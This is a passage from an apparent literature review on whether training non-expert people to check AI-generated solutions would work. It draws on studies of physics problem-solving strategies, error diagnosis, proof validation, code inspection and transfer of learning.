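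One benefit of the training in Wright's study may not carry over from solving problems to checking solutions. Wright classified 1,337 mistakes in students' tests and exams and found that 46% were careless, such as miscopying a number or overlooking information. Another 46% were conceptual, such as choosing the wrong equation, and 8% were mistakes in algebra or trigonometry. He designed the strategy partly to slow students down so that they would make fewer careless mistakes. A person who checks an AI system's solution does not write it, so the habit of writing carefully would help them only if it also made them read more carefully.

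### Adding a strategy to group work

The University of Minnesota's programme combined its five-step strategy with group practice. Heller and Heller describe a typical session, in which groups of three students have about 35 minutes to solve a problem without books or notes. One student writes while all three discuss how the objects move, what to assume and which equations apply. The instructor listens and helps groups that need it, then has one member of each group put part of its solution on the board.

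Heller, Keith and Anderson (1992) tested the approach in a large introductory course and found that groups produced better solutions than individuals and that students at all levels of ability improved. Foster's review adds that the groups did better than even their best members at understanding the concepts, describing the physics usefully and matching the equations to the description. On two problems, students from the course also did better than traditionally taught students at the university.

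The group result has some bearing on oversight because, when one student writes and two others question each line, the two are judging someone else's solution as it appears. But the researchers scored only the finished solution, so we don't know how many errors the two caught or how many correct steps they challenged. The comparison with traditional teaching also can't separate the effect of the strategy from that of the guided group practice, since the Minnesota students had both.

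Foster tried to separate the effect of teaching a problem-solving strategy from that of group problem-solving by following students through two year-long courses in 1995–96. Both courses used group problem-solving, but only one taught the strategy. In that course, the lecturer demonstrated the strategy on every problem, teaching assistants coached students in using it, and graders gave credit for a logical argument. The chapter *Outcomes of Study* reports results for 24 students from each course across 26 problems. Foster scored how well they chose the physical principles, applied them, organised the solution and used mathematics.

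He found that teaching the strategy had a "minimal" effect on how well the group as a whole chose principles. The students who had learned it scored slightly higher on the first term's quizzes, but both groups then spent most of the year around level 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. At that level, a student's approach is appropriate but leaves out at least one principle that the solution needs. Even months of explicit training did not reliably prevent this kind of error, which includes leaving out the ball's spin.

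Foster interpreted the results more favourably. Students in the comparison group had significantly better grades than their classmates, while the group that had learned the strategy was typical of its course. Foster therefore thought the strategy had raised average students to the level of better-than-average ones. This interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on an imbalance between the groups that the study was supposed to avoid.

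The students who had learned the strategy also did better on tests of concepts. *Discussion*, the thesis's closing chapter, reports scores on the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of ideas about force and motion. The usual measure is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves, which was 0.67 with the strategy and 0.46 without it, compared with about 0.2 in most traditional courses. A class that started with an average of 50% would finish at about 84% with the strategy and 73% without it. This is a large difference, but the two courses had different lecturers. Foster cites earlier research suggesting that the lecturer matters little in such courses, but comparing only two courses cannot show whether that was true here.

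The benefit was clearest in mechanics, which the course covered early in the year. Neither group improved much after the first term, although both kept pace as the material became harder. Foster considered the strategy's value unclear once the course moved on to electricity and magnetism. On the last exam, the group that had learned the strategy did worse than it had on that term's quizzes, and its students seemed to be abandoning the strategy at about the same time. He suspected that they lacked a connected understanding of the new concepts, which the course seemed to present one after another without the links that force and energy provide in mechanics.

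Consistent with this pattern, Heller and Heller tell instructors to assume they must repeat every part of the teaching whenever a new topic begins. If students need more coaching to use the same five steps in the next part of their course, an overseer who learned the steps in mechanics may not use them well in an unfamiliar subject.

Whether students use a strategy also depends on the problem. *Teaching problem solving through cooperative grouping. Part 2* (Heller and Hollabaugh, 1992) found that groups were more likely to use an effective strategy on "context-rich" problems, which require students to make decisions about the physics, than on standard textbook problems. A student who can find a formula that fits has little reason to draw a diagram first. An overseer may also have little reason to draw one, because the AI system has already supplied the formula.

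### Better diagrams, but no better equations

Huffman (1997), in *Effect of explicit problem solving instruction*, tested an explicit strategy with 145 high-school students in eight physics classes. He randomly assigned four classes to learn the explicit strategy and four to learn one from a textbook, and tested the students before and after. According to Foster, the explicit strategy was Minnesota's and the teaching lasted six weeks.

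| Outcome | Difference between the explicit and textbook strategies |
|---|---|
| Quality and completeness of the physics representations | Better with the explicit strategy |
| Match between equations and representations | None |
| Organisation of the solution | None |
| Mathematical execution | None |
| Conceptual understanding | None overall |

The explicit strategy appeared to help female students understand the concepts, while the textbook strategy appeared to help male students do so. A single result like this is a weak reason to teach the two groups differently.

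The second row of the table matters most for oversight, because a diagram helps a checker find a missing term, such as one for the ball's spin, only if the checker compares it with the equation. Huffman's students learned to draw better pictures, but their pictures and equations matched no more closely than those of students in the textbook classes. The textbook classes were also learning a strategy, so perhaps both strategies improved the match equally. But the result gives no reason to expect that someone who has learned to draw a good diagram will also compare it with the equations. A course for overseers would probably have to teach that comparison separately.

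The study was also less precise than one that assigned 145 students individually, because students in the same class share a teacher and influence one another, so their scores tend to be similar. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the 145 students would provide about as much information as 54 students assigned individually, and if a fifth did, about as much as 33. A study of that size can easily miss a modest benefit. Huffman suggested that the effect was also limited because the teachers had never used an explicit strategy before and the teaching may have been too short. Foster, by contrast, saw a noticeable effect within the first six weeks of his university course, where students had more practice and support.

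### Strategy or knowledge of the subject

Some of the benefit attributed to strategies in these programmes may come from better-organised knowledge. *Teaching science problem solving*, an overview of experiments published between 1985 and 1995, found that the effective treatments all addressed the structure of learners' subject knowledge. Teaching knowledge of strategies and giving students practice in solving problems had little effect. Group work did not help unless teachers combined it with something else.

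An experiment by Eylon and Reif shows that organising knowledge can help students even without a strategy. According to Foster's review, they presented the same physics argument to 36 students in different forms. Some saw a few major steps, each broken down into smaller ones, while others saw a single sequence of detailed steps, either once or twice. The students who saw the two-level version did significantly better on complex tasks. Reif reports that they could recall the argument better, adapt it when its premises changed and trace the effects of errors in it. An AI system could present its solutions in this two-level form, which might help even an overseer with no training.

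Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues instead made students analyse problems as experts do. Foster describes their 1993 study of 42 students who had just finished a mechanics course with a grade of B or better. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups, which all worked through the same 25 problems over three weeks. One group used a computer program that presented a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer, and turned the answers into a set of equations. The program had no information about the problem, so a student who answered wrongly got the wrong equations. The second group used a searchable list of 178 equations, and the third used a textbook.

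The three groups solved the problems equally well. But the students who had used the question program became better at recognising when two problems depended on the same principle, even if one involved a ramp and the other a spring. They also relied more on concepts when they explained how a physical situation would change. For an overseer, who already has a solution, recognising the principle might be more useful than being able to solve the problem. Someone who sees that a question is about conservation of energy can check whether the AI system counted all the energy. However, these students had already learned the principles, and the program mainly taught them to use that knowledge first.

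The overview's finding is consistent with the success of Heller and Reif's procedure, because that procedure included detailed knowledge about forces and how to find them. Two courses in Foster's review also combined a strategy with help in organising the subject. In the Netherlands, van Weeren and colleagues redesigned a first-year course in electromagnetism. They gave students worksheets that covered each stage of a solution and cards that set out the subject's key relationships. The students did significantly better in exams than those in earlier years, without spending more time studying. The Minnesota strategy had faltered in the same subject. The cards may partly explain why the Dutch course succeeded, but so much of the course had changed that nobody can be sure.

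Van Heuvelen's redesigned courses at New Mexico State University required students to draw a picture of the situation and then a physical diagram before writing any equations. In a course without calculus, his students scored 75% on five final-exam problems, compared with 40% for students taught traditionally. In two courses with calculus, the corresponding scores on seven difficult problems were 55% and 36%. These are the largest differences in exam scores among the classroom studies, but the extra drawing was one of many changes in what Foster describes as a radical restructuring of the whole course.

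If problem-solving depends largely on well-organised knowledge, training in general steps will help least when the overseer knows least about the subject. One encouraging result in the overview is that learners acquired problem-solving skills better when teachers gave them guidelines and criteria for judging their own work, together with immediate feedback. A course for overseers could give similar feedback by telling them after each verdict whether the solution was wrong, and where.

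### What the scores measured

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of the strategy. Most of the classroom studies compared whole courses, and their students were learning the physics at the same time as the strategy. The laboratory experiments avoided both problems but involved few people.

| Study | Learners | Assignment | Comparison | Had they already learned the physics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
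| Larkin and Reif | 10 | Random, by student | Equal time on other training | Yes, just before |
| Heller and Reif | 24 | Random, by student | Less explicit procedure, or no guidance | Yes |
| Mestre and colleagues | 42 | Random, by student | List of equations, or textbook | Yes |
| Huffman | 145 | Random, by class | Textbook strategy | No |
| Foster | 48 | By course | Group work without the strategy | No |
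| Wright | 83 | None | Frequent and infrequent users | No |

The way researchers mark solutions can also exaggerate the benefit. *Development and Validation of a Physics Problem-Solving Assessment Rubric*, the dissertation behind Docktor and Heller's rubric, notes that the field had no standard way to evaluate written problem-solving. Researchers often made their own scales, which could reward what the course had taught. Heller, Keith and Anderson, for instance, gave credit for a useful description, a reasonable plan and a logical progression. A student who had learned the five steps would know to write these down, while an equally able student from a traditional course might do some of the same thinking without writing it down. Marking by correct final answers is less open to this problem, which is one reason Heller and Reif's results carry more weight than their small sample might suggest.

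Together, the experiments give good evidence that explicit teaching improves how students describe problems. The evidence that it leads to more correct answers is strongest when students follow a detailed procedure for a subject they have already studied. It is weaker when students must remember to use a general strategy, and in both Huffman's and Foster's studies, important parts of the solution did not improve.

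None of these tests of a problem-solving strategy measured whether students could judge someone else's solution. Even checking their own answers received little attention. The University of Minnesota's *Teaching Problem Solving* includes a marking scheme that divides 25 points among the five steps. In the first term, describing the physics earns 8 points and evaluating the solution earns 2. In the second term, evaluation still earns 2 while the other steps earn 5 or 6 each, so marks gave students little reason to spend time on it.

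Foster noticed that students who had learned the strategy often checked their units and compared their results with everyday experience. He left these checks out of his scores because the other course had not taught them, and counting them would have favoured the students who had learned the strategy. His thesis therefore does not show how often a check led a student to find a mistake.

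## Experiments on teaching people to find errors

Some experiments have studied checking directly, and they bear on the second of the four claims, that training improves how people check someone else's solution. People, not AI, wrote all the solutions in these studies, and most participants had already studied the subject.

### How often students check unprompted

Students rarely check an answer unless told to. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) analysed exam solutions from advanced physics courses. Of the 329 students who got far enough to check their answer, 20 (6%) wrote down a check of its units or its behaviour at extreme values. In *Upper-division student difficulties with Separation of Variables*, 2 of 234 students wrote down any check. Some students may have checked in their heads, but only two of the seven people interviewed for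 the second study checked anything unprompted.

The main obstacle to checking units seems to be habit. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* reports that 80% of 71 students correctly checked the units of a solution when an exam question told them to. Many students, however, have never learned how to test special cases. Special-case analysis includes testing limiting cases, but the chosen value need not be extreme. In *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018) interviewed 11 students from introductory courses. None used special-case analysis or knew of it, although the homework instructions for six of them had specifically suggested it.

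Students also see few examples of checking. *TA-designed vs. research-oriented problem solutions* (2016) found no answer checks in the model solutions that teaching assistants had written for beginners. The physicists surveyed by Hofmann and colleagues considered such checks indispensable, but said their own courses could spend more time on them.

Not having the habit of checking units and special cases matters less at work than in an exam, because an organisation can tell its overseers to do it. But Lenz's study of students shows that a written suggestion may achieve nothing if the reader doesn't know how to carry it out.

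### Teaching the checks

*Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005) describes classroom activities that teach students how, when and why to use checks such as special-case analysis. Warren compared two large introductory courses in 2004–05 to see whether the activities helped. His later research on unit and special-case analysis found that such activities could greatly improve students' understanding of both checks, and that this significantly improved their problem-solving. This is direct evidence that a course can teach the two checks, but the results do not include a detection rate or a false rejection rate.

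*Evaluation*, a marking guide for physics students, illustrates what there is to learn. To be rated competent, a student must identify the special case that gives the clearest test, then state and justify what should happen in that case.

An exam question by Kuo and colleagues comes closer to oversight. In the question, a bullet of mass m and speed v hits the middle of a hanging rod and sticks in it. The rod has length L and mass M and can swing about its top end. A fictional student says that just after the collision the rod turns at a rate of 3Mv/(2mL). The question asked students whether this was plausible and told them not to work out the rate themselves.

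The formula has the correct units, so a unit check would not catch the mistake. But according to the formula, a heavier rod would turn faster and a heavier bullet would turn the rod more slowly, when the opposite is true. The formula also gives an impossible speed. With a 1.8 kg rod and a 0.4 kg bullet, a bullet arriving at 100 m/s would be moving at about 340 m/s after getting stuck. Someone could notice either problem without being able to derive the right formula.

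The researchers analysed the answers of 324 students, mostly engineers, from three parallel sections of the same course. Two sections had spent the term on what the researchers call mathematical sensemaking. In one homework problem, students guessed which of two thrown rocks would land faster, calculated the answer, and then explained any disagreement between their guess and their calculation. The sections' motto was to work out why wrong explanations are wrong as well as why right ones are right. The third section was taught more conventionally.

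Students in both sensemaking sections were significantly more likely than those in the conventional section to reject the formula for a valid reason, but they were no better at solving problems. One sensemaking section, whose lecturer was new to large classes, scored 0.38 standard deviations below the conventional section on six standard questions but still did better at judging the formula. This suggests that people can learn to check solutions without first becoming better at solving problems. However, the researchers did not assign students to sections at random, and physics education specialists taught both sensemaking sections. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because 94% of students in the sensemaking sections agreed to take part, compared with 56% in the conventional one.

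Students earned credit only for giving a valid reason to reject the formula, not just for being suspicious of it. But the exam included no correct formulas for them to judge, so nobody knows how many of those they would have rejected.

Another question on the exam suggests that false rejections could be common. Two masses joined by an explosive fly through the air until the explosive goes off, which stops one mass and doubles the speed of the other. The explosion raises their kinetic energy from 1.25 to 2.5 joules, so their total mechanical energy increases. Only 19% of the students who relied on conceptual reasoning alone answered correctly. About half of them said the energy would stay the same, often because "energy is always conserved". A person who checked a correct solution against that half-remembered rule would reject it. Students who calculated the energies did much better.

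### Finding mistakes in one's own solutions

Edit Yerushalmi, Chandralekha Singh and their colleagues studied whether students can find mistakes in their own work. *Learning from mistakes* (2016) describes their method, which gives students class time and marks for writing down where they went wrong and why. The main experiment was in an introductory course with about 200 students, most of them preparing for medicine. They first solved a difficult quiz problem about the force on a roller-coaster passenger at the top of a circular bump. In the next class they received photocopies of their own solutions and had to circle and explain the mistakes.

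One class received an outline of the correct solution and a form listing the steps of good problem-solving. Another received a complete written solution, and a third had only the final answer, the textbook and their notes. Cohen, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Differences in Diagnostic Skills between Physics Students*, scored how well the students diagnosed their mistakes in the physics. Mason, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Diagnosis, Scaffolding and Transfer*, added the results for an easier problem. Yerushalmi, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Self Diagnosis on Subsequent Problem Solving Performance*, looked at how the students did on an exam less than a week after they had diagnosed the difficult problem. All scores run from 0 to 1.

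| Help while diagnosing | Diagnosis, difficult problem | Diagnosis, easier problem | Later exam problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the solution and a form | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Complete written solution | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Final answer, textbook and notes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

On the difficult problem, students without a model solution found few of their mistakes, even though they knew the right final answer. An overseer usually has neither a model solution nor the final answer. On the easier problem, the extra help made no difference. Mason and colleagues attribute this to a solved problem in the textbook that looked different but used the same two principles. An overseer who can find a similar solved problem in a reliable source may therefore need less help from an expert, although recognising the similarity also takes skill.

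Students diagnosed omitted principles more often than misapplied ones. Depending on the help they had, 35% to 55% of those who had left out a principle fully diagnosed the omission, but only 10% to 15% of those who had misapplied a principle fully diagnosed that mistake. An omission is easy to see when the model solution contains an equation that the student's own solution lacks. A misapplied principle can be harder to see because both solutions may use the same equation and differ only in what was put into it, as when a student uses a hoop's moment of inertia for a solid ball.

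The form helped most where its questions were specific. It included questions about what was missing from students' description of the problem, their plan and their check of the answer. Many students had calculated a new mass for the passenger instead of the force the problem required. Among students who made this mistake, 64% of those given the form and outline fully recognised it, compared with 33% of those given the complete solution and 11% of those given the textbook. Each class received one kind of help, and different teaching assistants ran some of the classes, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

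Diagnosing a mistake well did not reliably lead to better solving later. Yerushalmi and colleagues write that the class with the form did significantly better on the later exam problem than a class that had diagnosed nothing (0.53 versus 0.42), but by their own figures, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. The class with the complete solution did worse than the class with only the textbook. *A Framework for Understanding the Patterns of Student Reasoning Difficulties* (2015) puts the textbook class's advantage at 46%. The researchers suspect that students with a complete solution merely compared it with their own line by line, while the others had to think. This is plausible, but every student could read the full solution online before the exam, and the gap between these two classes was not statistically significant either.

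Comparing solutions line by line can also cause false rejections. *Motivating reflection in problem solving* (2025) describes three advanced students who corrected their homework against model solutions, often by looking for particular steps. One had the right answer but was unsure whether his work was wrong, because his algebra differed from the model solution's. An overseer who compares an AI system's solution with a textbook's could wrongly reject it if the AI system used a different valid method.

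### Practice on other people's mistakes

In a troubleshooting task, students diagnose a flawed solution that a teacher or researcher has written. Ailabouni (2017) tested in two tenth-grade classes with the same teacher whether a year of these tasks improves diagnosis. Both classes worked in pairs on eight computer activities about lenses, mirrors and other topics in optics. The 30 students in the troubleshooting class diagnosed a fictional student's wrong solution, using prompts about the principles involved, and then compared their diagnosis with a model diagnosis. The 37 students in the other class solved similar problems themselves, saw model solutions and diagnosed their own work.

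The troubleshooting class became significantly better at diagnosing wrong solutions, and the other class did not. The improvement lasted into the next school year and was clearest in students' explanations of how the fictional student's idea differed from the correct one. Both classes improved equally in their understanding of optics. So practice in solving problems, even with model solutions to learn from, did not by itself make students better at finding errors. This fits Kuo's exam, where students who were better at judging a formula were not better at solving problems.

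After the first and third activities, students diagnosed mistakes no better than before the course. The gain became significant only towards the end, at the seventh activity, so a one-afternoon workshop would probably have shown no improvement. At first, many students pointed out a mistake without explaining it. Later, the best named the principle and explained how its correct use differed from what the fictional student had done.

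This is the most relevant physics experiment for training overseers, but it compared only two classes, and the final test closely resembled the troubleshooting class's practice. The final test also gave students a correct solution beside the wrong one, which they did not have at the start. Both classes had this help, so it cannot explain why only one improved, but an overseer would not have it. All the solutions students diagnosed were wrong, so they never had to decide whether a solution contained a mistake.

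Running such tasks well also takes skill. Ailabouni (2011) followed teachers who wrote troubleshooting tasks for 152 students in nine classes. The teachers wrote good tasks but overrated their students' diagnoses. If the people giving feedback overrate an explanation, the learner will not find out that it is incomplete.

Another approach is to show people several solutions and ask which is correct. Richards (2010), in *Selecting the Correct Solution to a Physics Problem When Given Several Possibilities*, found that participants checked whether each solution was internally consistent and discussed features that differed between solutions, such as the principle each one started from. An overseer could ask an AI system for several independent solutions and look for errors where they disagree. This method would miss any mistake that all the solutions shared.

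### Worked examples that contain errors

Educational psychologists have studied flawed solutions mainly as a way to teach the subject. Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*, taught university students to solve probability problems. Some students saw only correct solutions, while others saw both correct and incorrect ones, with the errors either highlighted or left for them to find.

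Students with good prior knowledge solved unfamiliar problems better after studying a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, while those with little prior knowledge did better with only correct solutions. Highlighting the errors helped the students with little knowledge but not the others, who could presumably find the errors without help. Non-expert overseers resemble the students with little knowledge. If the same pattern holds for oversight, a course for non-experts should start with correct solutions, then add incorrect ones with the errors marked, and remove the marks only when the learners know more.

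But low prior knowledge does not always stop people from learning from errors. In *Delayed learning effects with erroneous examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015), 390 school students took a computer course on decimals. One group studied and corrected wrong solutions, and the other solved ordinary practice problems. The groups did equally well at the end, but a week later the group that had corrected errors was ahead by about a third of a standard deviation, whether the students had started with high or low knowledge. The course guided students through each error and gave them feedback, which may be why those with little knowledge also benefited. Decimals are also much simpler than the probability problems Große and Renkl used.

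Both experiments measured how well people solved problems afterwards, not how many errors they could find in other people's solutions. They are therefore more useful for deciding how to arrange practice than for estimating how much it would improve people's oversight.

### Judging mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof, like a long physics derivation, can go wrong at a single step while every other line is correct. In *Validations of proofs considered as texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave four short arguments to eight undergraduates who were about to begin a course on proof. Each argument was supposed to show that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number, but only one was valid.

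On first reading, the students judged 46% of the arguments correctly, about as well as if they had guessed. By the end of the interview, after rereading the arguments and answering questions about them, they judged 81% correctly. The researchers had not taught them how to check a proof, so time and attention must account for much of the improvement. But because three of the four arguments were invalid, a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. The final score therefore does not show how much the students' judgement had improved and how much they had become stricter.

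In *Proof validation in real analysis*, Alcock and Weber (2005) showed 13 undergraduates an argument that the square roots of the whole numbers grow without limit. The only support for this conclusion was that each square root is larger than the one before. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the numbers ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on also keep rising, yet never reach 1. Only two students rejected the argument for this reason at first, but most of the others did so when the interviewer drew attention to the faulty step. These students had the knowledge they needed but had not checked whether one line justified the next.

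In *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave students a short booklet that taught them to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines and what they already knew, and showed how this differs from paraphrasing. In the first experiment, with 76 undergraduates, trained students scored nearly one standard deviation higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. In the second, eye-tracking showed that trained students moved back and forth between lines more often. In the third, students received about 15 minutes of training in a lecture, and the benefit was still present around three weeks later.

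These are large effects for so little teaching, but the tests measured only comprehension. The students answered questions about what a proof meant and how it worked, and did not have to decide whether it was valid. Someone who explains each step to themselves should be more likely to notice one that doesn't follow, but they could also invent a justification for a false step, especially if they trust the author and know little about the subject. Giving the same booklet to people judging a mixture of valid and invalid proofs could show which happens more often.

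### Checklists and structured reading in software

Software engineers inspect documents and code for faults before anyone runs the program, and they have compared inspection methods in controlled trials. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected descriptions of what a system should do. Some students used their own judgement, and others used a checklist of general questions. A third group used "scenarios", which are procedures for finding a particular kind of fault, and different reviewers looked for different kinds.

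Students with a checklist found no more faults than those without one. Students with scenarios found roughly 35% more, and they did not miss more of the faults their scenarios didn't cover. The difference resembles the one Heller and Reif found between a brief set of hints and a full procedure for describing forces. But Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the experiment with Italian students and did not find the advantage of scenarios.

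Trials with program code have also had mixed results. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections by professional engineers and found no significant benefit from a checklist. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003) found that students using a checklist did better than students using two other structured ways of reading code. Their experiment did not compare the checklist with using no method, so it does not contradict Hatton's result.

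All these inspectors could program, so a checklist mostly reminded them of things they already knew to look for and added little. It might help non-experts more if they would never have thought of the questions, or less if they could not answer them. The trials also mainly measured how many faults people found, so they provide little evidence about false rejections.

### Which part of the training matters

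Asking people to look for a particular kind of error may provide much of the benefit of a checklist. *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) asked 150 developers to review code that contained a security weakness. Telling them to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a checklist brought no significant further benefit, even when its questions fitted the code closely. Any trial of a course for overseers therefore needs a comparison group that receives the same request but no training, so that the effect of the request isn't attributed to the course.

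Ailabouni's troubleshooting class benefited from more than being asked to find errors, since its students knew from the start that each solution was wrong and still took most of a year to improve. But they had both practice in diagnosis and feedback on it, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The other class also received feedback, but its model solutions showed students how to solve the problem, not how to describe what was wrong with someone else's attempt. Feedback on the diagnoses therefore probably helped, and a trial could test this by giving two groups the same flawed solutions and showing only one group the model diagnoses.

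Subject knowledge seems to limit how much the other ingredients can help. The students who judged the square-root argument could use a hint because they knew what growing without limit meant. The bullet formula was easier to judge because everyday experience is enough to know that a heavier rod is harder to turn. Training in checks should therefore help non-experts most with errors that conflict with something they already know. With other errors, a well-trained overseer may not recognise that a statement is false even after someone points to it.

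Practice also affects how strict an overseer is. When every exercise contains a mistake, learners have good reason to keep looking until they find one, and in real work that habit would lead them to reject correct solutions. A course could avoid this by including correct solutions and telling learners when they reject one. None of the physics experiments did this, so they do not provide both rates needed to calculate d′.

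## Whether the skills carry over to unfamiliar subjects

An overseer who learned to check solutions in mechanics may next have to judge a circuit design, a chemical calculation or a computer program. Irving and Askell hoped that skill in judging arguments would carry over to new subjects, even where expertise does not. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) distinguish near transfer, in which a skill carries over to closely related tasks and settings, from far transfer, in which it carries over to more distant ones.

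Someone who goes from doing mechanics homework to checking an AI system's code moves from solving to checking, from one subject to another, and from human errors to AI errors. Each change needs its own evidence. For example, Ailabouni's troubleshooting class became better at checking, but only within optics and on a fictional student's mistakes. Most research on transfer concerns the change of subject, and nearly all of it measures how well people solve problems.

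Testing an extreme value makes sense in many subjects, but the checker has to know something different each time.

| Solution to check | Extreme to try | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest safe angle for a ladder | No friction | The ladder slides at any angle |
| Voltage across one of two resistors in a row | That resistor has zero resistance | A plain wire has no voltage across it |
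| pH of a dilute acid | Almost no acid | Pure water has a pH of 7 |
| Program that averages a list of numbers | An empty list | Dividing by zero causes an error |

The usual formula for the pH of a strong acid is −log₁₀ c, where c is the concentration in moles per litre. If c is 10⁻⁸, the formula gives a pH of 8. This is wrong because pure water has a pH of 7, higher values are alkaline, and adding acid can't make water alkaline. Someone who doesn't know these facts would see 8 as a reasonable answer.

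### The case that knowledge does the work

Some of the best-known evidence that skill depends on knowledge of the subject comes from chess. Tricot and Sweller (2013), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work*, describe the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's comparison of masters with weaker players. Masters did not search more moves, but after seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, they could rebuild it with 70–80% accuracy, compared with 30–40% for weaker players. When later researchers arranged the pieces at random, the masters' advantage disappeared. They had a large store of familiar positions rather than better memories in general. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* reports that familiarity matters even among chess experts, who performed like players about one standard deviation stronger when working on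 positions from their own specialty.

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found a similar difference in physics when they asked doctoral students and undergraduates to sort problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as ramps, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as conservation of energy. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981) concluded from a related series of studies, in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, that novices often do not know when to use the physics they have learned, and that gaps in their knowledge can stop them from making key inferences.

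These results raise a difficulty for any course that begins by teaching people to represent a problem, because what people put in a picture depends on what they already know. An overseer who groups problems by their objects may treat the rolling ball like a block on a ramp and leave out its spin.

Tricot and Sweller argue that everything useful a school can teach is specific to a subject. They think very general strategies, such as comparing the current state with the goal and trying to reduce the difference, are so useful that humans evolved to acquire them without teaching. They also report finding no randomised trial that taught a general thinking strategy, changed one factor at a time and tested people on tasks very different from those used in training.

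The lack of trials is a good reason for caution, but the evolutionary argument is weaker. If people acquired the habit of checking automatically, more of the physics students in the exam studies and in Lenz's interviews would have shown it. Studies of experts also look at skills people have after years of practice, so they don't show what a beginner would gain from a short course.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Tricot and Sweller accept that people can learn to use a general skill in a new subject, but they count knowing how to use it there as subject-specific knowledge. A course that taught people to test extreme cases in both circuits and code would therefore not be evidence against their view. For oversight, the definition matters less than how much of the course a person would have to repeat for each new subject.

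The psychologist Daniel Willingham applies the argument to judging as well as solving. MindShift, an education news site, quotes him as saying that readers who lack background knowledge will not understand an author's claims. An overseer without that knowledge would therefore be unable to start checking a solution.

### The case for general strategies

In *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989), Perkins and Salomon argue that general strategies and subject knowledge work together, and that both camps have oversimplified. In *Teaching Transfer* (1988), they describe a person who rents a truck for the first time and can drive it because they already drive a car. The example is encouraging, but a truck has the same controls as a car and follows the same rules of the road. An overseer who moves from mechanics to chemistry has fewer similarities to rely on.

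*Rocky Roads to Transfer*, by the same two psychologists, Salomon and Perkins, describes two ways that skills can transfer. After long and varied practice, a new situation can trigger a skill automatically. People can also deliberately draw out a principle and look for places to use it. A course in checking could use both by having learners test extreme cases in mechanics, circuits and programs, and then put the common rule into words.

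Experts in different fields seem to face similar decisions when they solve problems. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked scientists, engineers and doctors how they had solved a real problem at work, and identified 29 decisions that came up across all the fields. This suggests that one list of questions could help people check AI-generated solutions in many subjects.

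But the experts relied heavily on models specific to their own field to make those decisions. An engineer and a biologist may both ask what they can safely ignore, but neither could answer that question in the other's field. The method may also have exaggerated the overlap between fields. The researchers drafted a list of decisions from early interviews and then looked for them in 31 more, and a decision described broadly enough will turn up in any field.

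The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The National Research Council's *Education and Learning to Think* (1987), a review by the psychologist Lauren Resnick, accepts that general skills exist but warns that people may be unable to use them without enough knowledge of the topic. The two sides still disagree about whether general training helps people who have only some of that knowledge, as many non-expert overseers do.

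### Transfer between algebra and physics

The clearest experiments on moving a method between technical subjects are in Bassok and Holyoak's *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics* (1989). The experiments used two school topics whose problems can be solved with the same equations. In algebra, students learn about sequences that grow by a fixed amount, such as an allowance that rises by 25 cents every year. In physics, they learn about objects whose speed increases by a fixed amount every second.

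Six able ninth-graders learned the algebra topic and six learned the physics topic, each until they could solve every problem on a test. The next day they attempted problems from the other topic, without being told that the topics were related. The algebra students used their new method on 13 of 18 physics problems, while the physics students used theirs on 2 of 18 algebra problems, with one student accounting for both.

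Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to how schools teach the topics. Algebra students learn that the equations apply to any steadily growing quantity, while physics students learn them as facts about speed, time and acceleration. The physics student who made the connection had to work it out. In a problem about a growing tree, she compared its starting width to "the beginning speed". On the next problem, about metal rods, she spoke of "the first amount", so the idea was already becoming more general.

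The other physics students did not get more answers wrong, because they could use slower methods they already knew. On the problems that required summing a series, they took an average of 3.9 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the algebra students on the matching physics problems. Someone checking AI solutions in an unfamiliar subject may not know a slower method to use instead.

In a second experiment, 22 college students learned the algebra method with word problems about only one topic (money, numbers of people or moving objects), then used it on 75–85% of problems about a topic they had not practised. Examples about motion worked as well as the others, so the earlier physics students' difficulty did not come from the topic of motion. For a course in checking, this suggests that presenting a limiting case as a general method may matter more than which subject the examples come from.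 However, these students had spent years learning to ignore the story in a word problem, and few people have had similar practice with limiting cases.

A third experiment showed that people can overlook a method they know. Students who read about the concepts of motion before attempting the physics problems used the algebra method on 35% of them, compared with 59% for students who had read a general introduction to physics or only a short paragraph. The subject-specific terms and explanations around the equations in an AI system's solution might similarly lead an overseer to overlook a method they know.

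Telling people that something they know is relevant can make them much more likely to use it. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak in the early 1980s, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. About 30% used the idea from the story unprompted, and about 75% did so after a hint to use it. A hint like this can't supply a fact people never learned, such as the pH of pure water.

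### Teaching strategies explicitly

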